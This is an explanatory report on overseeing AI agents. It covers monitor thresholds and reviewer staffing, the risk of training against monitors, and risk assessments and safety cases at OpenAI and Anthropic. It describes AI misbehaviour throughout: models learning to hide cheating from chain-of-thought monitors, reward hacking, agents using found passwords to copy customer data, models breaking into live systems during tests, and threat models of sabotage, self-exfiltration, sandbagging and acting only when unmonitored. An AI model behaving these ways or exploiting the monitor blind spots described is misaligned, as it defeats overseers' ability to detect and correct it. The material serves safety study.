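A lower threshold for flagging sessions catches more bad ones but produces more false alarms, so the right setting depends on the possible harm. An agent that can only edit a practice copy of some code needs less attention than one that can change the company's security settings. A company could use a low threshold for agents with dangerous permissions and a higher one for other agents.

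### Staffing the review of alerts

If dismissing a false alarm in this illustration takes 20 minutes and establishing the facts of a real case takes three hours, staff would need about 360 hours a day to handle the alerts with the monitor alone. The second reviewer would reduce that to about 32 hours, nearly 26 of them spent on real cases. If each person can do six hours of careful reading in a shift, the company would need 60 people on duty every day without the second reviewer and five or six with it.

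Alerts also arrive at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes about four people working 40-hour weeks, or five allowing for holidays and illness. It takes about ten people to fill two posts, so that one person can investigate while another watches for new alerts. A company that wants quick responses would need all ten even if its monitor raised only seven alerts a day, as OpenAI's did in early 2026.

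OpenAI said in July 2026 that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown about 22-fold in six months. If the number of sessions in the illustration grew as much and the error rates stayed the same, 29 alerts a day would become about 630, and 32 hours of work would become about 710. A company could hardly hire and train reviewers that quickly, so either the false alarm rate would have to fall or machines would have to decide more of what human reviewers see.

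OpenAI sends alerts to two teams, which makes sense because reviewing them requires different kinds of knowledge. A security specialist can tell whether a login exposed customer data, while a safety researcher can tell whether the behaviour is a new pattern in the model. Neither reviewer should be the person who started the session, for the same reason that engineers should not close alerts about their own agents. Agent logs can contain trade secrets and personal messages, so the company has to decide in advance who may read them.

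Reviewers who dismiss 20 false alarms for every eight or nine real cases may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. Managers can check for this by planting a few realistic cases among the alerts and counting how many the reviewers recognise. They should probably also track how long reviewers spend on each alert. If that time falls from 20 minutes to four while the number of alerts doubles, the team is too small, even if it has no backlog.

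### Checking whether the monitor works

The illustration assumes that the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions. A real company has to estimate that rate, and it cannot count the bad sessions that nobody noticed. To estimate the rate, OpenAI tests the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system.

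Recorded incidents are the easiest test cases to use. The company runs the monitor on old sessions where it knows something went wrong and counts how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 38 out of 40, the measured rate is 95%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The bigger weakness is that recorded incidents include only misbehaviour that somebody has already found, so a monitor could do very well on them and still miss a kind that nobody has noticed.

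The same weakness affected a check that OpenAI reported in March. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others too. This is reassuring as a minimum, but employees mostly report what they happen to see. An outside researcher objected that matching their reports is a low standard for a system that may have to catch an agent trying to hide. OpenAI replied that its models' reasoning was easy to monitor at the time, so a model planning to evade the monitor would probably reveal the plan. It also said that testing the monitor against harder attacks was a high priority.

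Audits of current traffic can find unfamiliar misbehaviour, but they need a very large sample. The monitor in the illustration misses one bad session a day. People who read 100 randomly chosen sessions a day would come across a missed one about once every 27 years. An AI that read a random 5% of sessions would come across one about every 20 days. Human auditors can find more by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the threshold, or on agents with unusual permissions, but the rate they find would not apply to all the company's traffic.

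Outside testers from METR found several gaps in OpenAI's earlier monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but METR has not evaluated the fixes (Claims Journal).

### Why training against a monitor is risky

A company whose monitor catches a model misbehaving may want to use the same monitor in training to penalise misbehaviour, so that the model learns to stop. But a model can avoid the penalty by becoming harder to catch instead of behaving better.

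Suppose a model earns one point if a set of software tests passes, but it cannot make them pass honestly. The company subtracts a point whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. An honest failure earns nothing, and so does cheating after writing out the plan, because the penalty cancels the reward. Cheating without writing out the plan earns a full point. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most, so over many attempts the model will tend towards hidden cheating, even without any intention to deceive.

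OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent, so a company that looked only at its monitor's results would have seen an apparent improvement.

Companies still need to monitor training, because models can learn bad habits during it. For several weeks in the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier practice tasks for unreleased models. It then introduced a monitor, modified to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk tasks are on hold until people review them.

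A company could discard attempts that a monitor flags instead of penalising them. This reduces the pressure on the model to avoid detection but does not remove it, since undetected cheating is still rewarded. Goodfire suggests using probes to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and repairing them before training continues. That seems safer because it changes the task instead of teaching the model what the monitor flags.

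Choosing between versions of a model by how many alerts they trigger can have the same effect, as can choosing by results on reserved tests. A company can check for this by keeping one monitor out of all training decisions. If alerts from the monitor used in training fall by 90% and alerts from the reserved monitor barely change, the model has probably learned to avoid triggering the first monitor.

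### Reasoning that models do not write down

Monitors that read text also become less useful if models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

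In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warns that if future models continue the trend, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring systems can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can reverse some of the changes, and is looking at alternatives such as monitoring activations. The warning weakens its March reply to critics, which relied on models revealing their plans.

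The agent in the invented case would still leave a command in the log, however little it wrote about its reasons. Reading actions alone works well when an action is plainly wrong, but badly when it could be honest or dishonest, as when an agent reports a convenient but mistaken result in a safety experiment. In such cases, monitoring the model's activations could provide evidence that is in neither its actions nor its text.

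### Practice at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides the company's internal controls into asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after the event, and blocking interventions, which can prevent an action. The blocking interventions include sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that stop some actions. An earlier Anthropic risk report makes the same distinction and describes the code reviews as AI-assisted. By the end of August, the company had extended asynchronous monitoring to most internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. This is an improvement, but outsiders cannot compare the coverage with OpenAI's figures because Anthropic gives neither a percentage nor a definition of the total.

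Anthropic also monitors models using *interpretability* research, which studies what a model's internal computations mean. Its interpretability team had long tried to explain fully how models work, but this proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team described a shift towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. A translation might reveal something that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests for something researchers chose beforehand, such as whether the model is cheating. Translations can also be wrong, and mistakes are hard to spot when the text is fluent.

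Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can add evidence to an alert or help explain an incident afterwards, but a company should not treat a lack of findings as proof that a model is behaving well. The main defence is therefore still to read the model's actions and written reasoning, although Anthropic expects that reasoning to become less informative.

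*Rogue AI agents* points out that finding something meaningful inside a model does not show that the finding improves safety more than watching what the model does. A company can test this by running a text monitor and an activation monitor on the same recorded incidents, setting both to produce the same number of false alarms, and counting the cases that only the activation monitor catches. Goodfire's results suggest there would be some such cases, at least for reward hacking, but do not establish how many there would be in a company's ordinary traffic.

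Google DeepMind has also published work on probes, but its aim is to catch people who misuse its models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* compares its method with a similar one from Anthropic. Both first run probes, which take little compute, and then send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use activations from all stages of the model's computation and are run on the user's request together with the answer, to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google's probes use activations from a single middle stage and are run only on the request, to detect cyberattacks, which are harder to tell apart from legitimate work. Known ways around the safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method Google tested.

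A monitor that reads only the request would be of little use against a misbehaving agent. In the invented case, the engineer's request for faster software tests was harmless, and everything that went wrong came later. There seems to be no public description of how Google monitors its own employees' agents that compares with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Google's interpretability researchers changed direction a year before Anthropic announced its own shift. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes their move from an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models to practical problems on which they can measure progress.

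## Writing a risk assessment

A company deciding whether to keep using a model needs more than a percentage from a test or a count of alerts. Someone has to work out what harm the model's behaviour could lead to, how likely that harm is, and how much of it the safeguards would prevent. A written risk assessment sets out this reasoning so that other people can check it.

### From a test result to a decision

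Suppose the company whose agent copied customer records has to decide whether staff may keep using the model. The assessors first identify the harm they want to prevent, which is customers' records reaching outsiders. Using a password without permission is bad behaviour, but it isn't the harm they are assessing.

They then describe how that could happen. For example, an agent might find an old password, log in to a database and copy records to a machine with weaker protection, where an intruder finds them. Listing the events one by one shows where a safeguard could interrupt them and which ones the company has no evidence for.

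The assessors next estimate likelihood and severity. Staff run 200,000 agent sessions a month and, according to the logs, a usable password turns up in 1% of them, or 2,000. In the fixed test, the agent used such a password in 6% of runs, so the assessors expect about 120 uses a month. One in 20 of these passwords opens a customer database, so about six of those uses would involve customer data. Most copies would never reach an intruder, but a few would be very expensive, so the assessors estimate an average cost of $500,000 a case. Without safeguards, the company should therefore expect to lose about $3 million a month.

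The assessors then account for the safeguards. A technical block stops 80% of attempts to use found passwords, and the monitor catches 70% of the rest in time. The residual risk is therefore 6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 cases a month, or about four a year.

This multiplication is correct only if the monitor catches attempts that get past the block as reliably as it catches others. If both safeguards look for passwords in the usual format, an oddly formatted one may get past both. If the monitor catches only 20% of what the block misses, the company should expect almost one case a month. The test result is also uncertain. With 200 runs, a measured rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 10%, so the expected number of cases could be anywhere from two to seven a year, rather than four.

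Finally, somebody has to decide whether four cases a year is acceptable. If the company had set a limit of one a year beforehand, the assessors would recommend deleting old passwords or restricting the agents. If it had set no limit, a manager under pressure to meet a deadline could decide that four was acceptable.

Companies have no record of past disasters to count when they assess the worst risks, such as a model sabotaging safety research or escaping its developer's control, so they have tried other ways of judging these risks.

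### Capability thresholds

One approach is to ask what a model could do and require stronger safeguards once its abilities reach a certain level. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses "tiers" of ability for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control means people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It includes conduct by the model that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it.

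| Loss-of-control tier | Ability to do work | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks of many steps, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, when a tester strongly prompts it |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of test and the monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

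Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of tests and compares the scores with levels chosen in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached the next tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company therefore also considers evidence from experts who probe the model by hand and from more expensive outside tests. It treats a model's results in any one round of testing as the minimum the model can do, because better tools or instructions might improve them. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

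Someone then has to judge the residual risk based on the tier and the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, OpenAI's rule is not to deploy the model without further safeguards. If it is acceptable, the company records why, including foreseeable conditions that could invalidate those reasons.

Capability thresholds are sound because a model that cannot carry out an attack will not do so, whatever its tendencies, and ability is easier to test than intention. A company that states its thresholds in advance also finds it harder to explain away an awkward result.

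### Ability and behaviour

A tier still gives little information about how a model behaves in use. The agent in the invented case needed no special skill to log in with a password from an old file, and it did not try to hide the command. A Tier 1 model could do the same more often than a Tier 3 model, which might always ask for permission first.

A model with more dangerous capabilities can still show fewer signs of misalignment. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received only about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

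In 2026, the company OpenAI paused a long-running model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes some of the trouble with the model to its persistence, which also made it useful.

A model's tier stays the same when a team gives it access to another database, or when the monitor stops reading a department's logs. OpenAI's framework lets assessors consider such changes by drawing on monitoring after release and investigations of incidents. The company also promises to update a model's safety report if new connections to OpenAI's own systems materially increase the risk. But assessors weigh this evidence using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and the framework has no table showing how much each factor should count.

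The loss-of-control tiers are also difficult to apply because a Tier 2 model can, by definition, evade detection across a variety of tests. It might therefore evade the tests that are supposed to place it in Tier 2. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

### Pairing risk with control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking two kinds of measurement together. A *risk indicator* measures something that makes harm more likely, and a *control indicator* measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator passes a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level. Other industries already use such indicators to manage risk.

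For AI agents, the risk indicator might be task autonomy, measured as the longest task staff give an agent without a person checking its work. The matching control might be a monitor, measured by the share of sessions it reads and the share of planted misbehaviour it catches in those sessions.

| Longest unchecked task | Minimum coverage | Minimum catch rate | Bad sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
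| Under 1 hour | 80% | 75% | 40% |
| 1 to 8 hours | 95% | 85% | 19% |
| Over 8 hours | 99% | 92% | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With 95% coverage and a catch rate of 85%, the monitor detects 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, of bad sessions and misses 19%. The share missed roughly halves from one row to the next because this company assumes that bad sessions become twice as common at each step and wants the number it misses to stay the same.

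Suppose that in March the longest task is six hours, coverage is 96% and the catch rate is 88%, so the company meets its targets. In June, one team starts giving agents 20-hour tasks. The model and its tier have not changed, but the controls now fall short. The company has to improve its monitoring or shorten the tasks.

These indicators change with how staff use a model, so they suit internal deployment better than a pre-release test does. The targets depend on the assumption that bad sessions double, which a company would have to check against its own records. The table is also based on the assumption that unmonitored sessions are no worse than monitored ones, which is doubtful when many of the unmonitored sessions come from researchers with unusual set-ups. A manager who has to report 99% coverage may also be tempted to leave traffic that is hard to monitor out of the total.

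### Safety cases

When a few indicators cannot capture a risk, a company can write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to make a claim, give reasons for it and attach evidence to each reason, so a reader can find the weakest part. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called on governments to consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules, and to encourage AI companies to write and share them.

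Anthropic (2025) tried out this kind of argument in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which it finished in October of that year. By sabotage, the company means actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but "not completely negligible". It relied on three claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
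- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic tested the claim about hiding with evaluations including SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a harmless task and a harmful side task without being caught. With extended reasoning, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. However, Anthropic was not confident that it had seen the model's best performance. It also acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning.

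Anthropic then assessed nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each, it considered how much reassurance came from Opus 4's limited abilities, the model's apparent goals, the company's chances of noticing and responding, and circumstances specific to that route. It was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm the company, which was also the least direct route to catastrophe.

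The pilot had no formal role in Anthropic's decisions, because Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold that would have required such a report. In a note at the time of publication, Anthropic described the work as "very much a pilot" and mentioned unresolved disagreements with its two review teams, one from METR and one internal.

Anthropic later rearranged the argument. The first three claims in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned experience with earlier models, the alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. Anthropic still cited the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, but now as a reason to think the model could not undermine the assessment.

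### Anthropic's August 2026 report, claim by claim

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its voluntary safety policy with a version that requires periodic risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). The company publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August report describes the situation as of 15 July and covers misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

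The part on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, all of them from the pilot. A model might do safety research badly on purpose, either in general or at chosen points. It might hide weaknesses in code, or poison training data, to help a later model. It might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It might also undermine work at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

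Anthropic divides the misalignment that could lead there into three kinds. Some of it the company already knows about. Unknown misalignment can be *pervasive*, which means that it appears across a broad range of situations, or *context-dependent*, which means that it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stops it × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

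Adding the three products gives the total for the eight routes. Anthropic uses words such as "low" instead of numbers, but the formula still shows what it has to establish in each part of the argument. Known misalignment certainly exists, so the argument depends on limited harm and good safeguards. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the argument depends mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist, because a model that had hidden it from every test might also get past the safeguards.

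| Anthropic's claim | Main support | Does it depend on monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Poor results in tests of hidden reasoning and action | Little, but most other claims depend on this one |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour seems to come from eagerness to do the task | Partly, because staff have to notice misbehaviour |
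| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments and the alignment assessment | Partly, because no such case has come to light |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence, and the difficulty of causing a catastrophe | Partly |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, blocking controls and the company's response | Heavily |
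| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same safeguards, with much less confidence | Heavily |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | A review of each route | Partly, where Anthropic expects to detect an attempt |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Lack of motive, and the difficulty of doing it unnoticed | Partly |

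Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. If models have them, a clean monitoring record is weak evidence that they behave well, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail. The claim that models lack these capabilities may be less secure for newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

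Claim 5, which covers harm inside the company that staff could still reverse, makes the most direct use of monitoring. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts at such harm and that a monitor would cover many of them. It argues that the monitor would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the harm. Suppose the monitor covers 90% of activity and catches 80% of the attempts within it. The chance of detecting a single attempt would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If the model made three independent attempts, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.28³, or about 98%.

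That result is impressive, but it assumes that the model does not choose when to act based on whether it is being monitored. If the model acts only where nobody is monitoring, the probability of detection is zero however often it tries. Claim 1 is supposed to rule this out, so the two claims are less independent, and together less reassuring, than a list of eight claims implies.

Recent incidents also raise doubts about the claim that staff would notice. In cybersecurity tests meant to run without internet access, Claude models broke into real computer systems because the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and in August found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched 481 million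 transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This larger search is decent evidence that such break-ins were rare, but detecting one after seven months is too late for most safeguards to help.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as very low "but higher than for previous models". In August, the company raised the rating from very low to low.

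Anthropic said it raised the rating because of the recent disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had announced the first three break-ins on 30 July, and on 4 August the UK's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but raised the rating because it had become less certain.

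Senior staff argued on both sides of the decision. Their disagreement became public because Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, to review a draft of the report, and then published the review. The model, which took 24 minutes, called the part on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but criticised one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version when it could have included a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Publishing the review revealed a disagreement that the company might otherwise have kept private, although a model's review of its own developer's report is not independent evidence.

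In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter author thezvi agrees with the new rating but thinks the old one would have been impossible anyway. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

Anthropic was also less sure of its measurements of its models' abilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links this to tests on which the models already score near the maximum, and which therefore cannot show how much a new model has improved. On automated research, the company concluded that AI had made its work significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

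The report also corrected Anthropic's February rating of the risk from its models, raising it from very low to low. The company had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback, where filters that block help with biological weapons were switched off. Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company said that finding this problem made it more likely that others like it remained undiscovered.

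### Making the case before training continues

Anthropic's periodic reports describe existing models, which staff may have used for months. OpenAI has started to ask for evidence earlier. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks for rewards. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller runs and gathered "more evidence of alignment". *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that a significant number of other research projects had to wait for tougher security. OpenAI says the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Its September 2026 guidelines provide for safety cases before training continues.

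A safety case at this point has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Staff can test the current version, but the purpose of the training run is to change it. They might argue that the sandbox would contain the model even if it became much better at hacking, that monitors read all of its activity during training, and that the run will stop for new tests at fixed points. The first two arguments do not depend on predicting how the model will behave. The stops limit how far the model can change before staff test it again.

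The timing gives such a case more influence than a report that comes out afterwards. If the argument fails, the company can leave the run switched off, and no customer loses a product. But an idle run wastes a lot of computing power and time, so the people writing the case will be under pressure to finish it.

### Judgement presented as measurement

Terms such as "tier", "residual risk" and "very low" can make an opinion look like a measurement. Anthropic publishes no probabilities with its ratings, and its staff could not agree on a precise estimate in the 2025 pilot. The scale is also coarse, as the rating in the April update was still "very low" even though the risk had risen.

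A numerical estimate of risk is not necessarily better than a written argument. If nobody can say whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million, choosing a figure would only hide the disagreement, whereas a written argument gives critics specific claims to dispute. thezvi accepts several of Anthropic's claims but rejects Claim 6, because if pervasive misalignment had gone undetected, the company would be unlikely to have prevented its effects. He also rejects Claim 7, because Anthropic prepared its defences with the eight routes in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about a route nobody has thought of. He points out that the damage at OpenAI came largely from agents pursuing their tasks carelessly, while Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm.

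These are strong objections, and the rating of "low" does not resolve them. Companies could make the judgement easier to check by stating what would change it. For example, Anthropic could say that it would withdraw Claim 5 if the catch rate for planted misbehaviour fell below a specified level.

### Reports that do not block a release

A company can also report risks frankly without changing what it does. Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally when the August report appeared, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, despite the higher rating. Anthropic had also reworded two of its thresholds. The biological weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may meet the old description but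 do not meet the new one.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the basic principle of the 2026 policy. He would prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even when a particular case seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons for an exception.

The main reply comes from researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Their paper, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not fulfil. The researchers expect the reports to increase transparency, though the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. They also worry that competitors will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

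Publishing the reports has had some effect. thezvi was initially sceptical of them but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it had no obligation to reveal. Without the reports, outsiders would probably not know about the missing filters. But disclosure works through embarrassment and public pressure, which act more slowly than a company can release a model. OpenAI's pause of its largest training run was a more effective restraint because it required evidence before the run could proceed, although OpenAI itself decided when there was enough.

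### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels", but its framework gives no probability. The legal definition of serious harm it uses describes how bad an event must be, but not how likely it may be. Two companies could follow the same text while one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such harm and the other accepted a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Older industries have such figures. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial activity should expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death no higher than 1 in 10,000, and that a risk of 1 in a million was broadly acceptable. Regulators could use long records of industrial accidents to check estimates against such limits. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they could not yet show convincingly that they met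 such a limit.

A limit could still be useful. A company would have to explain why it believed the risk was below the limit, and it would be clear when nobody could explain this. The organisation that profits from the risk would also no longer choose what level is acceptable.

In its reports, Anthropic considers both the total risk from its models and the extra risk they add, given that other companies build similar ones. The extra risk may be small if a competitor would release a comparable model anyway. But every developer can make the same argument, and total risk can then grow while each company truthfully reports that it adds little.

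## What reviewers of a risk assessment need to see

The people who write a company's risk assessment also choose its evidence. In the invented assessment of agents that use passwords they find, the company expected about four cases a year to get past its safeguards, partly because its monitor caught 70% of the attempts that a technical block had missed. An outside reader can check the multiplication, but staff may have measured the 70% on attempts that were easier to catch. A reviewer can find this out only from the test records or from someone who will answer a direct question about them.

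A precise figure can also depend on a choice that readers never see. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a person would need to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on the tasks unusually often. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A report that gave only the 11-hour figure would be accurate, but its readers would not know how much the figure depended on the way METR scored cheating.

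### Access to the model, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. Too little of any of these can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or to credit a model with an ability it lacks (a false positive).

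Evaluators with *black-box* access to a model can send it requests and read its answers and sometimes its chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word. *White-box* access covers everything, including activations and the ability to train the model further. Evaluators who can use only the public product are in the worst position, because its filters may hide what the model can do and usage limits may leave them with too few runs.

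Evaluators with only black-box access can also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with grey-box access could read the answer's probability after a single attempt.

Evaluators need to know how the company trained the model, which safeguards it uses and what its own tests found. Without this information, they may overrate a model that saw the test questions in training, or underrate one that works much better with a tool only the company's staff have. They also can't tell whether the company has published only its most favourable results.

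Evaluators who are short of time can miss mistakes in their tests. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it reviewed many failed runs by hand and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The difference did not affect METR's conclusion, but an evaluator without time for that review would have reported the lower figure, unaware of the faults.

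Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. AL1, the lowest, provides black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, for a very large jump in ability or a release that depends on the evaluators' results. The researchers intend the levels to clarify the European Union's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

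They based the levels on published work and discussions with experts, not on a count of the faults evaluators find at each level. The exercise in which four teams searched for a model's hidden aim provides some direct evidence, since only the team restricted to asking questions failed.

### The assurance checklist

Evaluators cannot learn everything by testing a model, however good their access. They may need to know what the company rewarded during training, or whether its staff have seen something that contradicts the evaluators' results. In 2025 METR began asking companies to confirm such points in writing, using what it calls an *assurance checklist*.

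METR first used the checklist for GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the evaluation lasted three weeks and METR could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. The checklist covered the assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended. Three of them, rephrased as questions, show how it worked:

- **Did training put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning?** OpenAI said no. If it had, a harmless-looking chain of thought would have been weak evidence of good behaviour.
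- **Does OpenAI know of tools or techniques that would drastically improve the model's performance?** It said it did not. METR therefore had less reason to fear that its estimated time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes was far too low.
- **Does any known evidence directly contradict METR's main results?** OpenAI said there was none, which made it less likely that METR had happened to choose unrepresentative tests.

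METR also ran a monitor over 789 test runs and found no clear evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. That result is stronger evidence if training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

A company's answers to a reviewer's checklist rule out a problem only if they are true. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an extended checklist and stated that it had not independently verified OpenAI's replies. One of the new questions was whether the model had unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. A company can change such arrangements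 quickly, so it should date an answer like this and promise to tell the reviewer when it stops being true.

A checklist just before release also comes late. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed, because the risks it studied begin before release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it could question the company about the report's argument as well as the model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and answers to the checklist and follow-up questions.

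The checklist asked whether Anthropic had penalised the model during training for revealing misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. This mattered for monitoring because such pressure can teach a model to leave bad plans out of its chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Its first answer seems to have been a misunderstanding of its own training rather than an attempt to mislead METR, but a reviewer who accepted that answer would have repeated the mistake.

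METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought the model might hide misaligned aims, or recognise tests, without writing anything down. This reduced METR's confidence slightly but did not change its verdict, because the model's abilities were so limited.

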